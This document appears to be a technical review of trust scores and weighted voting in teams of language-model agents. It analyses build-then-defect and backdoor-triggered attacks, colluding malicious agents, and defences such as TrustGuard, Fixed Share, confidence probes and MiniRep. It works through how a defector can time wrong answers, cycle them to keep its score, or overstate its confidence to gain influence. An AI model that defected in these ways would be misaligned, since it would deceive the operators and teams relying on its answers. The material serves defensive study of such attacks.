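Suppose an agent answers 30 questions correctly and then starts giving wrong answers. The agent or the person who controls it may have planned this from the beginning. An outsider may have altered an honest agent's instructions or memory. The provider may have replaced the underlying model with a version that is worse at this kind of question. Or the model may contain a backdoor, which makes it answer wrongly when it encounters a certain trigger phrase or situation, and the trigger did not appear in the first 30 questions.

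The record is equally uninformative in all four cases. If an honest agent and a future defector are each right with probability p, either one produces 30 right answers in a row with probability p³⁰, so such a record does not change the odds that an agent is honest rather than a future defector.

A good record rules out weak agents, but this can raise the share of future defectors among the agents that remain. Suppose one agent in a hundred will defect later but for now is right 95% of the time, and the other 99 are honest and right 80% of the time. An agent that answers 30 questions in a row correctly then has a 64% chance of being the defector. The example is extreme because no honest agent in it is as capable as the defector. But whenever attackers use better models than most honest participants, they will be over-represented among the agents with the highest scores.

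The right remedy depends on why the agent's behavior changed. If the provider announces a new version, the system can give the agent's past record less weight from that day, for example by halving its Beta counts. Threatening to withhold future trust can influence an agent that plans to defect, but not a model that has merely become worse. An agent with a hidden trigger may go back to answering correctly after each attack, so its score recovers even though the trigger is still there.

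### Why a record cannot prevent the first defection

The argument against relying on trust scores has three premises:

1. An agent's influence on the answer grows with its score.
2. The score depends only on questions that the system has already graded.
3. The agent chooses when to defect.

An agent can behave well until its influence is high and then defect. At that moment its score is the same as that of an honest agent with the same record. The system can lower the score only after grading the wrong answer, and by then the vote is over. A better update rule can reduce the number of later defections that succeed, but it cannot stop the first one.

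One reply is that the attacker has to do useful work to earn its score. The five-agent team used earlier shows how much this work helps. On questions with two possible answers, one agent is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. The table gives the team's accuracy when the best agent answers honestly and when it deliberately answers wrongly.

| Weight of the best agent's vote (others = 1) | Best agent honest | Best agent defects |
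|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote) | 78.6% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 13.0% |
| 5.4 (log-odds) | 90.0% | 0% |

Over 30 questions that the agent answers honestly, log-odds weights produce an average of 3.4 more right answers than a majority vote. Each defection reduces this advantage by 0.475 right answers, so the agent would have to defect on eight questions to cancel the benefit of having trusted it. The reply is good if all questions matter equally.

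It fails if the stakes vary. Suppose the agents decide whether to approve payments, and one payment is ten times as large as the others. Defecting on that question alone loses the equivalent of 4.75 right answers, more than the 30 honest questions gained. The question probably includes the size of the payment, so the agent can easily tell when to defect.

### How slowly the score falls

Once an agent defects, the damage depends on how quickly its score falls. The table is for an agent that gives 30 right answers and then only wrong ones, assuming that the feedback is always correct and that the moving average again starts at 0.5 with a rate of 0.15.

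| Wrong answers so far | Beta score | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

After 30 right answers, it takes 30 wrong ones to bring the Beta score back to 0.5, the score of a new agent. In general, it takes as many wrong answers as there were right ones, so an attacker who behaves well for longer also keeps undeserved trust for longer after defecting. The moving average falls below 0.5 after five wrong answers, however long the agent behaved well.

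Fast forgetting also affects honest agents. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its moving-average score is 0.8, three mistakes in a row lower the score to 0.49. Such an agent makes three mistakes in a row about once in 155 questions, so in a team of ten, this happens to one of the agents about every 15 or 16 questions. With a Beta score, the same three mistakes after 100 questions would lower the score only from 0.79 to 0.77.

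A score that falls quickly may also recover quickly. With the moving average, an attacker can alternate between 11 right answers and 4 wrong ones indefinitely. Its score is about 0.91 before the first wrong answer in each series and still 0.56 before the last. It is wrong on 27% of questions, and the system rates it above a newcomer each time.

### Steep weights increase the danger

The harm a defector does also depends on how the system turns scores into weights. Suppose three of ten agents have been right 95% of the time and the other seven 60% of the time. The three then submit the same wrong answer, and the seven all submit the right one. The three lose by 2.85 to 4.2 if each agent's weight equals its accuracy, but win by 8.8 to 2.8 if each weight is the log-odds of that accuracy.

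The log-odds rule's arithmetic is correct here. If the records still described the agents and their errors were independent, these votes would favor the three by about 400 to 1. The rule therefore gives the wrong answer the most weight when the records no longer describe the agents. Even one agent with a record of 95% outweighs seven with records of 60%, by 2.94 to 2.84 in log-odds.

The update rule determines how long the three keep winning. Suppose they were right on all of the first 30 questions, while the other seven were right on 18 each. From then on, the three defect and the seven are right on every question. If the system uses the log-odds of the Beta scores as weights, the defectors win six votes in a row. If it uses the log-odds of moving averages that start at 0.996 and 0.6, they win two. If it uses either score directly as a weight, they never win. Using the scores directly protects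 the system in this example, but gives up most of the accuracy that an outstanding honest agent could add.

### TrustGuard: penalising a fall more than rewarding a rise

Designers of reputation systems for peer-to-peer networks worked on this attack long before language-model agents existed. *TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) considers a node that behaves well until it has a good reputation, and one that alternates between building its reputation and "milking" it. In the paper's experiments, a simple average of ratings did not protect against this.

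One way to measure the effort an attack takes is to compare a node's behaviour, the fraction of transactions it handles honestly, with its trust value. Both lie between 0 and 1. The node is building its reputation through honest work when its behaviour is above its trust value, and misusing that reputation when its behaviour is below it. The attacker's effort is the long-run average of behaviour minus trust, which a good scoring rule should make as large as possible. This measure gives every transaction equal weight, so it misses an attacker that is honest in many small transactions and cheats in one large one.

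*TrustGuard* divides time into intervals and calculates a node's trust value from three quantities. R is its average rating in the current interval, H is a weighted average of its earlier ratings, and D = R − H is the change. The trust value is

T = αR + βH + γD,

where γ takes a small value γ₁ if the node has improved and a large value γ₂ if it has become worse, with γ₁ < β < γ₂. As an illustration, let α = 0.4, β = 0.6, γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.7. A node whose rating falls from a steady 1 to 0.5 gets a trust value of 0.45, whereas without the last term it would get 0.8. A node whose rating rises from 0.5 to 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.7. The sudden fall costs 0.35, and the equal rise earns only 0.05.

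*TrustGuard* can also make the history H pessimistic by weighting each past interval by 1/R, so that bad intervals count more. If a node's rating was 1 in nine intervals and 0.1 in one, its plain average is 0.91, but its pessimistic average is only 0.53. The bad interval keeps this effect until it drops out of the stored history. To store a long history in little space, Srivatsa and colleagues summarise older intervals in ever larger groups, so that ten numbers cover 1,023 intervals. This keeps the most recent behaviour in detail and lets old misconduct still have some effect.

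An ordinary moving average can also use different rates for rises and falls. Zhang and colleagues use 0.30 for falls and 0.08 for rises in one component of their system. At these rates, an attacker with a score of 0.9 drops below 0.5 after two wrong answers and needs 21 right answers to return to 0.9. It can therefore defect on only 2 questions in 23, compared with 4 in 15 when both rates are 0.15.

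The drawback is that the score no longer estimates accuracy. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time gets an average score of about 0.52, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 0.84. The agents keep the same ranking, because the two rates multiply every agent's odds by the same factor, 0.08/0.30. But a system that puts these scores into the log-odds formula without first correcting for that factor would give the 80% agent almost no weight.

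### Fixed Share: letting other agents recover

Lowering a defector's weight helps only if other agents have enough weight to replace it. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) studies prediction when the best source of advice changes from one period to the next. After each question, its Fixed Share method applies the penalties of the weighted majority algorithm, then takes a small fraction α of every agent's weight and divides the total equally among all n agents. Each agent then has at least α/n of the total weight.

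Suppose one of ten agents is right on the first 30 questions and each of the others is wrong on 12 of them. Under the original algorithm with halving, the first agent's weight is then 4,096 times that of any other agent. If it then defects while the other nine are all right, it wins nine votes before they overtake it. If it had instead been right on 100 questions while each of the others was wrong on 40, it would win 37. With Fixed Share and α = 0.05, it wins at most four, however long it behaved well beforehand, because the other nine together always hold at least 4.5% of the weight.

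Herbster and Warmuth compare their method with an ideal forecaster that knows in advance when the best agent changes and always follows the right one. If the loss on each question is at most 1, the extra loss is of order

k log n + k log(L/k),

where k is the number of changes and L is the ideal forecaster's own loss. The extra loss depends on how often the best agent changes, and the length of the record does not add to it directly.

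This bound is useful against an agent that turns bad and stays bad, but it offers little against one that defects on a single question and then returns to honest work. Treating that question as a separate stretch requires two changes of best agent, and the bound allows more extra loss for two changes than a single mistake adds.

### Limiting the influence of any one agent

A system can also cap each agent's weight, which limits the damage defectors can do before the system detects them. Suppose f of n agents defect together, while the others all give the right answer and each have a weight of at least 1. The right answer wins the vote if the cap is below (n − f)/f. For three defectors among ten agents, this threshold is about 2.33.

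A cap works much less well when the honest agents disagree. In the team of five, a cap of 3 keeps nearly all the benefit of the best agent while that agent is honest, as the earlier table shows. But if that agent defects, the team is right only when the other four all give the right answer, which happens 13% of the time. A cap below 2 raises the team's accuracy after the defection to 47.5%, but the weighted vote then always has the same result as a majority vote.

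If the operator knows which questions matter most, it can use trust scores for routine questions and count votes equally on important ones. This removes much of an agent's reward for waiting to defect. But if the best agent is honest, equal votes lower the team's accuracy on an important question by 11.4 percentage points. Equal votes are the better choice only if the chance that the best agent will defect on that question is above 19%. An operator that considers defection possible but unlikely may therefore do better with log-odds weights, even on the most important questions.

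### When defection does not pay

An agent that benefits from being trusted has a reason not to defect. The theory of repeated games describes how strong that reason must be to prevent defection. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting.

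Suppose that another round follows with probability δ, and that a player who defects once will face defection forever after. On average, cooperating throughout earns 2/(1 − δ), while defecting earns 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns at least as much if δ is at least one half.

The same reasoning applies to trust. Suppose an agent earns v from each question while the system trusts it, and defecting brings an extra gain G. The system detects the defection with probability q and then never trusts the agent again. Honesty is at least as profitable if

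G ≤ q · v · δ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.97 and certain detection, the agent should stay honest unless defecting is worth more than about 32 questions' earnings. If the system checks only one answer in ten, the limit falls to about three. The limit also falls if agents can regain trust. If trust returns in full after 11 honest answers, a defector that is certain to be caught loses at most about nine questions' earnings. Fast forgetting therefore shortens each attack but does less to deter agents from starting one.

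Tewolde and colleagues explain that reputation can sustain cooperation only if players see enough of one another's history and are likely to play again. They add that no player should know in advance which round is the last. An agent that knows the system will retire it after the next question no longer has a reason to protect its reputation.

Their experiments suggest that language models respond to such incentives, though unevenly. All six models they tested defected in single-round games. The models cooperated when they repeated a game with the same partner, but much less when partners changed each round. Contracts and trusted mediators worked best. The agents in these games pursued their own payoffs, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that answer questions and vote.

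The condition also assumes that honest work is worth something to the agent. An attacker that wants only to corrupt one particular answer is not deterred by losing its reputation afterwards. A large enough deposit, forfeited if the attacker is caught, can still deter it, even on the last question. Hu and colleagues proposed penalizing agents that report dishonestly by taking such a deposit, lowering their reputation and excluding them from future teams, but did not test whether these penalties deter dishonesty.

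### How seven voting methods fared

Zhang and colleagues tested build-then-defect attacks on teams of ten agents, three of them malicious. Each team worked through 100 tasks, and the attacks began after the first 30. The agents did not debate. Every method received the same stored answers, so differences in the results came only from how the methods selected, weighted and combined the answers.

The detailed results are for HumanEval Pro, a benchmark of Python programming tasks. Seven of the ten agents ran on the three strongest models, and the other three ran on the weakest. Two methods, a majority vote and an equal vote among seven randomly drawn agents, kept no scores. The other five used a moving average, the Beta score, EigenTrust, TrueSkill or Babylon, an open-source score that combines quality, correct formatting and the number of completed tasks. For each task after an initial period,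 these five methods selected the seven agents with the highest weights.

In the on-off attack, the malicious agents attacked on every task after the first 30. In the adaptive attack, only a selected subset deviated at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | No attack | On-off, strong agents malicious | On-off, weak agents malicious | Adaptive, strong agents malicious |
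|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83 | 45 | 48 | 81 |
| Random seven | 80 | 51 | 57 | 78 |
| Moving average | 79 | 77 | 80 | 80 |
| Babylon | 78 | 75 | 80 | 79 |
| EigenTrust | 79 | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| Beta | 79 | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| TrueSkill | 77 | 51 | 79 | 80 |

The majority vote lost far more than most of the methods that kept scores, although no agent could gain influence over it by behaving well. This is because of how the test combines programs. Two correct programs rarely have the same structure, so honest agents usually have no common answer to agree on. Each program receives up to 2 points for passing the examples in the task and 0.25 for basic validity. It also receives 0.9 times the share of the total weight behind programs with the same structure, and 0.35 times its author's share.

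With ten equal votes, an honest program that passes the examples and matches no other program scores 2.375. If three attackers submit identical programs that pass the examples but fail the hidden tests, each scores 2.555 and they win. The published figures fit this explanation. In the on-off attack by strong agents, the majority vote's output matched an attacker's program on 64% of the attacked tasks. In the adaptive attack, where a deviating agent may have no partner to match, the figure was 10%. The majority vote's collapse therefore results mostly from collusion on a task with many different correct answers. The vote would not collapse this way if the ten agents were each giving a number and most of the honest ones found the right one.

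The effect of misused trust is clearer in TrueSkill's results, which fell from 77% to 51% when strong agents attacked but did not fall when weak ones did. TrueSkill's weights grow exponentially with an agent's estimated skill, so the strong agents probably had most of the influence when they defected. The majority vote, which ignores agents' past records, did almost equally badly in both cases.

The Beta score lost only four points, even though it takes 30 wrong answers to bring an agent's score down to 0.5. Far fewer are enough to drop the agent from the best seven. If the attackers were right on 28 of the first 30 tasks and the honest agents on 24, and the honest agents continue to be right 80% of the time, the attackers' lead of four right answers disappears after five more tasks. Selection probably accounts for most of this resistance, since Beta scores differ too little for weighting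 alone to have stopped three matching programs. The test also favoured selection, because each method left out three agents and there were exactly three attackers. If there had been four, at least one would always have remained among the selected agents.

The feedback came from a small language model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to recognise correct answers. Across the five kinds of attack in its training, this grader rated only 31% of the attackers' programs as low quality, compared with 6% of the other programs. So the scores recovered from the attack with fairly weak feedback. But the on-off and adaptive attacks were both among those five, so the grader may do worse against an unfamiliar strategy.

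EigenTrust's success did not carry over to mathematics. On the MATH benchmark, averaged over seven kinds of attack, it scored 42.0%, below the majority vote's 43.8% and the Beta score's 54.4%. Attackers' answers got into its selected group on 94.8% of attacked tasks, almost exactly as often as under random selection. A likely reason is that EigenTrust replaces negative totals with zero. The grader rated about 45% of the non-attacking answers in mathematics as low quality, and if every agent's total was negative, all agents received the same weight.

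The adaptive attack did little damage to any method when strong agents were malicious. Its largest effect on HumanEval Pro was seven points, for the moving average when the malicious agents were chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues chose the attacking agents according to the scores in their own system, MiniRep, and applied the same plan to the other methods. An attacker that watched the Beta scores or TrueSkill ratings might have done more harm to those methods. The percentages they report also imply that the adaptive attackers were active on only 31 to 49 of the 70 available tasks. Each result comes from a single run of 100 tasks, so differences of two or three points mean little.

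None of the attackers waited for a valuable task, defected on it alone and then returned to honest work. The test would have shown little of the harm from such an attack, because every task counted equally and failing one would have lowered the result by only one percentage point.

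## Judging the present answer as well as the record

A trust score reflects only earlier questions, so it cannot prevent an agent's first defection. If the system also assesses the current answers before it counts the votes, it can reduce a trusted agent's influence on that question when the agent's answer looks wrong. The assessment can use the agent's own confidence or a separate inspection.

### Adding a check to the log-odds

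The log-odds rule can easily include such a check. Suppose an inspector marks 80% of wrong answers as doubtful, but also 10% of right ones. A doubtful mark then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.1/0.8, and a pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.2. On the log scale, a doubtful mark subtracts 2.1 from the answer's weight and a pass adds 1.5. An agent that has been right 95% of the time normally has a weight of 2.9. This falls to 0.9 if its answer is marked doubtful and rises to 4.4 if the answer passes.

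The check may still be too weak to stop a group of trusted agents from winning with a wrong answer. In the earlier team, three agents with records of 95% submit the same wrong answer, and seven with records of 60% submit the right one. Without a check, the wrong answer wins by 8.8 to 2.8. The inspector examines the answer, so its verdict on three identical answers counts only once. Even if it judges both answers correctly, the wrong one still wins, by 6.8 to 4.3. To overturn the vote, the inspector would have to be correct about 95% of the time.

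This calculation still assumes that the three agents are as reliable as their records, which is false once they defect. A system designed to handle defection therefore has to cut the weight of a doubtful answer by more than the log-odds rule would. But an honest agent then also loses more weight when the inspector wrongly doubts its answer.

### Confidence instead of a record

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, weight answers by confidence and keep no records. They approach the problem through Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how a network of computers can reach agreement when some members fail arbitrarily, including by sending false messages. Classical methods work only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, but Zheng and colleagues report good results with six faulty agents out of seven.

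Two probes measure confidence. The prompt probe asks the agent to state a number between 0 and 1 with its answer. The hidden-state probe takes the numbers that the model computes at one layer as it writes, averages them over the whole answer, compresses them from about 4,096 values to 256, and passes them to a simple classifier trained to predict whether the answer is right. On test answers in school mathematics, this classifier was right about 85% of the time.

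Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than it is. The system then outputs the answer with the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. One agent with a confidence of 0.95 therefore beats six that agree on another answer with an average confidence of 0.94.

With the hidden-state probe, the system gave the right output on every question in all seven network arrangements. With the prompt probe, it was right on 90% to 100% of mathematics questions but only 20% to 40% of questions from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The wording may explain part of this failure, because on XSTest the prompt called for a rating of how sure the agent was that it should answer the question, not of whether the response was good.

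These results are weak evidence about attackers, because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In the prompt tests, the faulty agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the honest one on GPT-4o mini. On mathematics, 59% to 70% of the initial answers were right, so most of the faulty agents' answers must have been right.

The hidden-state tests were harder in one respect, since only one agent in seven started with the right answer. But Zheng and colleagues used just ten questions per task, picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The six faulty agents ran on the same model with almost no randomness, so each question was nearly a single comparison between a right answer and a wrong one. The stronger model's mathematics probe ranks a right answer above a wrong one about 92% of the time. At that rate, it would get all ten comparisons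 right about 43% of the time, so a fallible probe could still get a perfect score. Repeating the same questions in other networks adds little evidence.

A real attacker could defeat the prompt probe by claiming complete confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) raises this objection and proposes that the agents receiving an answer calculate the confidence instead. The attacker then no longer supplies its own weight, and the method becomes a form of inspection. An agent cannot fool the hidden-state probe just by stating a false value, but the probe needs access to the model's internal computations. The probe was also trained on honest mistakes, and a model that deliberately writes a wrong answer may have different hidden states.

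### Does confidence track correctness?

Confidence can influence the result before any votes are counted. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes systems that show each agent's confidence to the others, and systems that use it to decide whether to hold a debate. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) prompts debaters to treat confidence scores as a sign of how reliable each argument is. An overconfident agent may then persuade other agents as well as gain weight for its own vote.

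*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports how well confidence predicted correctness in debates about whether sources supported a text. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were random. The AUROC was 0.535 in the first round and 0.606 in the second. Answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, while those between 0.9 and 1.0 were right only about 58% of the time.

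A confidence of 0.95 gives a weight of 2.94 when used as a probability in the log-odds formula. An accuracy of 58% justifies a weight of only 0.32, so the system would give such an answer about nine times too much influence. Agents also tended to stay as confident as they had been, with a correlation of 0.69 between their confidence in the two rounds. The correlation between second-round confidence and correctness was only 0.10.

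In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its own words. In their debates about essays, a Constructor argued for a score and an Auditor looked for flaws in the argument. GPT-4o mini wrote both sides, and GPT-5 mini rated the reasoning. On average, confidence correlated with these ratings at 0.34 for the Constructor and 0.18 for the Auditor. It was better at detecting serious failures such as invented evidence, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the Constructor and 0.63 for the Auditor.

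These figures compare confidence with a judge's opinion of the reasoning, not with whether the resulting score was correct. They are also somewhat inflated, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest correlation for each rating. Despite the paper's title, neither agent had instructions to deceive.

Throughout most of its response, the Constructor's words also had probabilities about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's. A vote weighted by word probabilities could therefore favour agents that build a case over agents that criticise one, regardless of who is right.

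Training can improve the numbers that agents report. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trains agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, with a reward based on logarithms. In its basic form, an agent that states a confidence of c earns ln c if it is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time then earns

0.7 ln c + 0.3 ln(1 − c)

on average, which is highest at c = 0.7. The reward makes accurate confidence the best policy for an agent that goes through this training. It has no effect on an attacker that joins with a model of its own.

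### How MiniRep sets a weight

MiniRep, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, combines a record with an inspection of the current answer. It works in the following order.

**Support from other answers.** MiniRep first measures how well an answer agrees with the rest, counting copies of one model as a single source. In this support score, overall agreement has a weight of 45%, agreement across different models 25%, and whether the answer matches the most common one among the other models 15%. Another 10% depends on whether agents that run on the same model agree, and the last 5% on how concentrated the team's answers are.

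The verifier, the small language model (1.5 billion parameters) that graded answers in the build-then-defect tests, then estimates the probability that the current answer is right. It reads the question, the response and the number of agents that gave each answer, so the answer's popularity can affect its estimate. It does not receive the agent's name, the correct answer or any hidden tests.

**Quality.** MiniRep combines the two results into a quality score:

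quality = support + 0.75 × (verifier − support).

The verifier normally supplies three quarters of the score. Its share falls to 64% if support is at least 0.80 and the verifier's estimate is lower, which makes it harder for the verifier alone to override a broad consensus. Bad formatting can reduce quality by up to a quarter.

**The behaviour model.** A small neural network estimates the risk that the agent is attacking. Its eleven inputs include disagreement with the team, an unusual length, and phrases that tell others to ignore their instructions or falsely claim that everyone agrees. MiniRep combines this risk with the verifier's doubts into an alarm score:

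alarm = 0.55 × risk + 0.30 × (1 − verifier) + 0.10 × manipulation,

where manipulation measures the suspicious phrases. An answer that MiniRep cannot read adds 0.05. In the most typical case, MiniRep flags an answer if the verifier's estimate is below 0.16 and the risk is at least 0.68. It makes an exception for answers that agree well with the team and with other answers from the same model, if they contain no suspicious phrases. It flags at most three of the ten agents.

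**The weight.** MiniRep then adjusts the weight that the agent has earned from its record:

new weight = record weight × exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8r) × m.

For an unflagged agent, r is the larger of a quarter of the alarm score and half of the agent's recorded suspicion. For a flagged agent, r is at least 0.90. The multiplier m is normally 1, but it is 0.01 for a flagged agent, and a recent history of suspicion multiplies it by a further 0.02.

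After limiting the combined weight of agents that share a model, MiniRep selects seven of the ten agents. Where possible, it includes at least three different models and no more than three agents from any one model. It considers flagged and recently suspended agents last. It then repeats the quality adjustment within the selected group and holds the weighted vote.

### One weight worked through

The record weight depends mainly on two long-term averages, the verifier's estimates and the quality scores:

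record weight ∝ (average verifier estimate + 0.03)⁶ × (average quality + 0.03)³.

Further factors reduce an agent's influence if its recent answers have become worse or looked suspicious. Both averages include twelve imaginary answers with low values, 0.18 for the verifier and 0.30 for quality, so a new agent has to give good answers to gain influence.

These powers turn modest differences in score into large differences in weight. Suppose three agents have averaged 0.8 on both measures over 30 questions, and seven others have averaged 0.6. With the imaginary answers included, and before any deductions for suspicion, each of the three has about nine times the record weight of each of the seven (1 versus 0.113 when the highest weight is scaled to 1).

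The next question asks for the centre of the circle. The three trusted agents defect and submit (3, 1), while the other seven submit (3, −1). If MiniRep used only the record, the wrong answer, (3, 1), would win by 3 to 0.79. The table applies the formula to one honest agent and one attacker, with three possible assessments of the attacker's answer. The scores are invented, and all answers are perfectly formatted.

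| | Honest agent | Attacker, verifier doubts it | Attacker, doubted and flagged | Attacker, verifier believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record weight | 0.113 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Support | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Verifier | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Quality | 0.775 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.675 |
| Behaviour risk | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Alarm | 0.115 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| r | 0.029 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
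| New weight | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.000001 | 0.42 |

In the second column of numbers, the attacker's quality is 0.625 below the median of 0.775. The exponent is 3 × (−0.625) − 8 × 0.1225, or about −2.86, so the attacker keeps less than 6% of its record weight. The honest agents now have higher weights than the attackers, and the wrong answer loses even though MiniRep has not flagged any agent. A flag would reduce the attacker's weight to about a millionth.

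In the last column, the verifier accepts the wrong answer, and the low support hardly matters. Each attacker keeps 42% of its record weight, which is still nearly five times an honest agent's weight, so the wrong answer wins. Because the record weights are so steep, MiniRep depends heavily on the verifier when trusted agents defect.

### Cooldown and recovery

MiniRep updates the records only after it has finalized its output. A flag on an agent starts a cooldown that covers the next three questions. On the first, the combined penalties reduce the agent's weight by a factor of millions, even if its new answer is good. An answer that MiniRep cannot read gets no vote but does not count as evidence of an attack.

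An agent can recover by giving good answers. An answer counts as good if it has no flag and its quality is no more than 0.05 below the median. Once the agent has given three good answers in a row, each additional one makes the suspicion recorded against it fade faster.

Under the published rules, if the flagged attacker in the example goes back to answering as well as before, it regains less than a tenth of its normal weight after five good answers and most of it after ten. An attacker can therefore defect, answer honestly for about ten questions and be influential again. MiniRep tolerates this better than a system without a check, because the attacker's next wrong answer must also get past the verifier.

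### Averages over 112 attack conditions

Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with the seven methods from the build-then-defect tests. They tested every combination of four team line-ups, four choices of the three malicious agents and seven attacks, for a total of 112 conditions per benchmark. In three of the attacks, the malicious agents coordinate on a wrong answer, either by picking it at random, by searching for the one likely to do the most damage, or by supporting it with different responses. Two others are build-then-defect attacks. In the last two, a malicious agent changes one arithmetic operation or one boundary value in an honest answer.

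The benchmarks were MATH, HumanEval Pro and GoEmotions, in which agents label the emotions in a short text. The table gives average scores in per cent. The GoEmotions score is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer contains some of the right labels.

| Method | MATH, no attack | MATH, attacked | HumanEval Pro, no attack | HumanEval Pro, attacked | GoEmotions F1, no attack | GoEmotions F1, attacked |
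|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.25 | 43.75 | 79.50 | 51.75 | 36.42 | 27.89 |
| Random seven | 56.25 | 43.48 | 78.75 | 56.13 | 33.63 | 27.76 |
| Moving average | 54.75 | 53.85 | 77.50 | 74.69 | 35.81 | 34.14 |
| Babylon | 54.25 | 52.54 | 77.00 | 72.20 | 35.64 | 33.72 |
| EigenTrust | 56.00 | 42.01 | 76.50 | 77.92 | 35.32 | 28.53 |
| Beta | 55.25 | 54.37 | 76.75 | 73.87 | 35.89 | 34.87 |
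| TrueSkill | 51.75 | 48.56 | 77.50 | 71.01 | 35.56 | 33.61 |
| MiniRep | 66.75 | 61.95 | 77.75 | 78.15 | 34.42 | 33.94 |

MiniRep's clearest success is on MATH, where it beat the Beta score by 7.6 points under attack. Its lead was larger without an attack, at 11.5 points. Attacks lowered MiniRep's result by 4.8 points and the Beta score's by only 0.9. Much of MiniRep's advantage therefore comes from choosing better answers in general rather than from resisting attackers.

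MiniRep's advantage also depends on having good answers to choose from. It led the next best method on MATH by 12.7 points under attack when teams were drawn from a random mix of models, but with teams of only weak models it scored 35.7%, slightly below the Beta score's 36.0%.

On HumanEval Pro, MiniRep led EigenTrust by only 0.23 points under attack. On GoEmotions, its F1 was the second lowest without an attack and 0.9 points below the Beta score's under attack. It led on the share of texts with exactly the right set of labels, though, by 21.2% to 19.6% under attack. The methods compared on GoEmotions differ in their counting rules as well as their weights. The other methods assemble a set from the most heavily supported labels, while MiniRep chooses one of the sets that agents submitted.

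MiniRep limits attacks mainly through the adjusted weights it applies to the selected answers, rather than by keeping attackers out. On MATH, its selected group included at least one attacking answer on 51% of the attacked questions, compared with 31% for the Beta score. When an attacking answer was selected, the final output matched an attacker's answer 26% of the time with MiniRep and 41% with the Beta score.

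### Build-then-defect attacks on MiniRep

The table adds MiniRep's results from the build-then-defect tests on HumanEval Pro. For each condition, it shows the percentage of tasks solved by MiniRep and by the best of the other seven methods.

| Malicious agents | On-off, best other method | On-off, MiniRep | Adaptive, best other method | Adaptive, MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 78 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
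| Random choice 1 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 79 |
| Random choice 2 | 79 | 82 | 80 | 83 |
| Weak | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

MiniRep won five of the eight comparisons, tied two and lost one. Its output never matched an attacker's program. The comparison is demanding in one way, because the best other method varies by condition and an operator could not know in advance which to use.

The wins are still small, at one to three tasks out of 100. MiniRep solved 79 tasks with no attack, and it solved more than that under attack in most of these conditions, by up to four tasks. Differences of that size can clearly arise for reasons unrelated to resisting attacks.

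### What does the record add to the verifier?

If the verifier can tell good answers from bad ones, the system might do just as well by keeping no records and weighting answers by the verifier's estimates. Researchers could test this with an ablation, in which they remove one part of a system and measure what changes. Zhang and colleagues report no such ablation and acknowledge that their results cannot isolate the benefit of the verifier and behaviour model.

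The results on MATH without an attack suggest that checking the current answer matters more than the record. The other five methods that keep scores received the same verifier's estimates, but only after each question. They scored between 51.75% and 56.00%, no better than an equal vote among seven random agents. MiniRep, which also selects seven agents, scored 66.75%. Its records work differently from theirs, so the check may not explain the whole gap, but it is the most obvious cause.

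On HumanEval Pro, the record appears to contribute more than the judgment of the present answer. The verifier flags fewer than a third of the attackers' programs as bad, so a single check would miss most of them. EigenTrust, which uses the ratings only to build a record, still did about as well as MiniRep under attack.

A record can make weak evidence useful by collecting it over many questions. At the published rates for HumanEval Pro, an attacker receives about six low ratings in 20 attacks, while another agent receives about one low rating in 20 answers. The system can then tell them apart quite well, which it could not do from one program. But collecting this evidence takes time, so when an attacker needs only one success, the verifier is the only check on it, and the attacker's strong record counts in its favour.

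Two more tests of MiniRep would show how much the records and the check each contribute, one with the check but equal record weights for all agents, and one with the records but no check. Until someone runs them, an operator with a good verifier has no evidence that adding records is worth the effort. A bad verifier undermines the records as well as the check, because it also supplies the ratings they are based on, much as the judge does in Ebrahimi and colleagues' system.

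### Missed attacks and narrow tests

The flags were unreliable. Across the five kinds of attack in the training data, MiniRep flagged about 35% of attacking answers on MATH, 25% on GoEmotions and 9% on HumanEval Pro. It also flagged 9% of the other answers on MATH. At these rates, if all three attackers were active, MiniRep would flag about one attacker and 0.7 other agents per MATH question. Roughly two in five flags would then suspend an agent that had made an honest mistake or no mistake at all.

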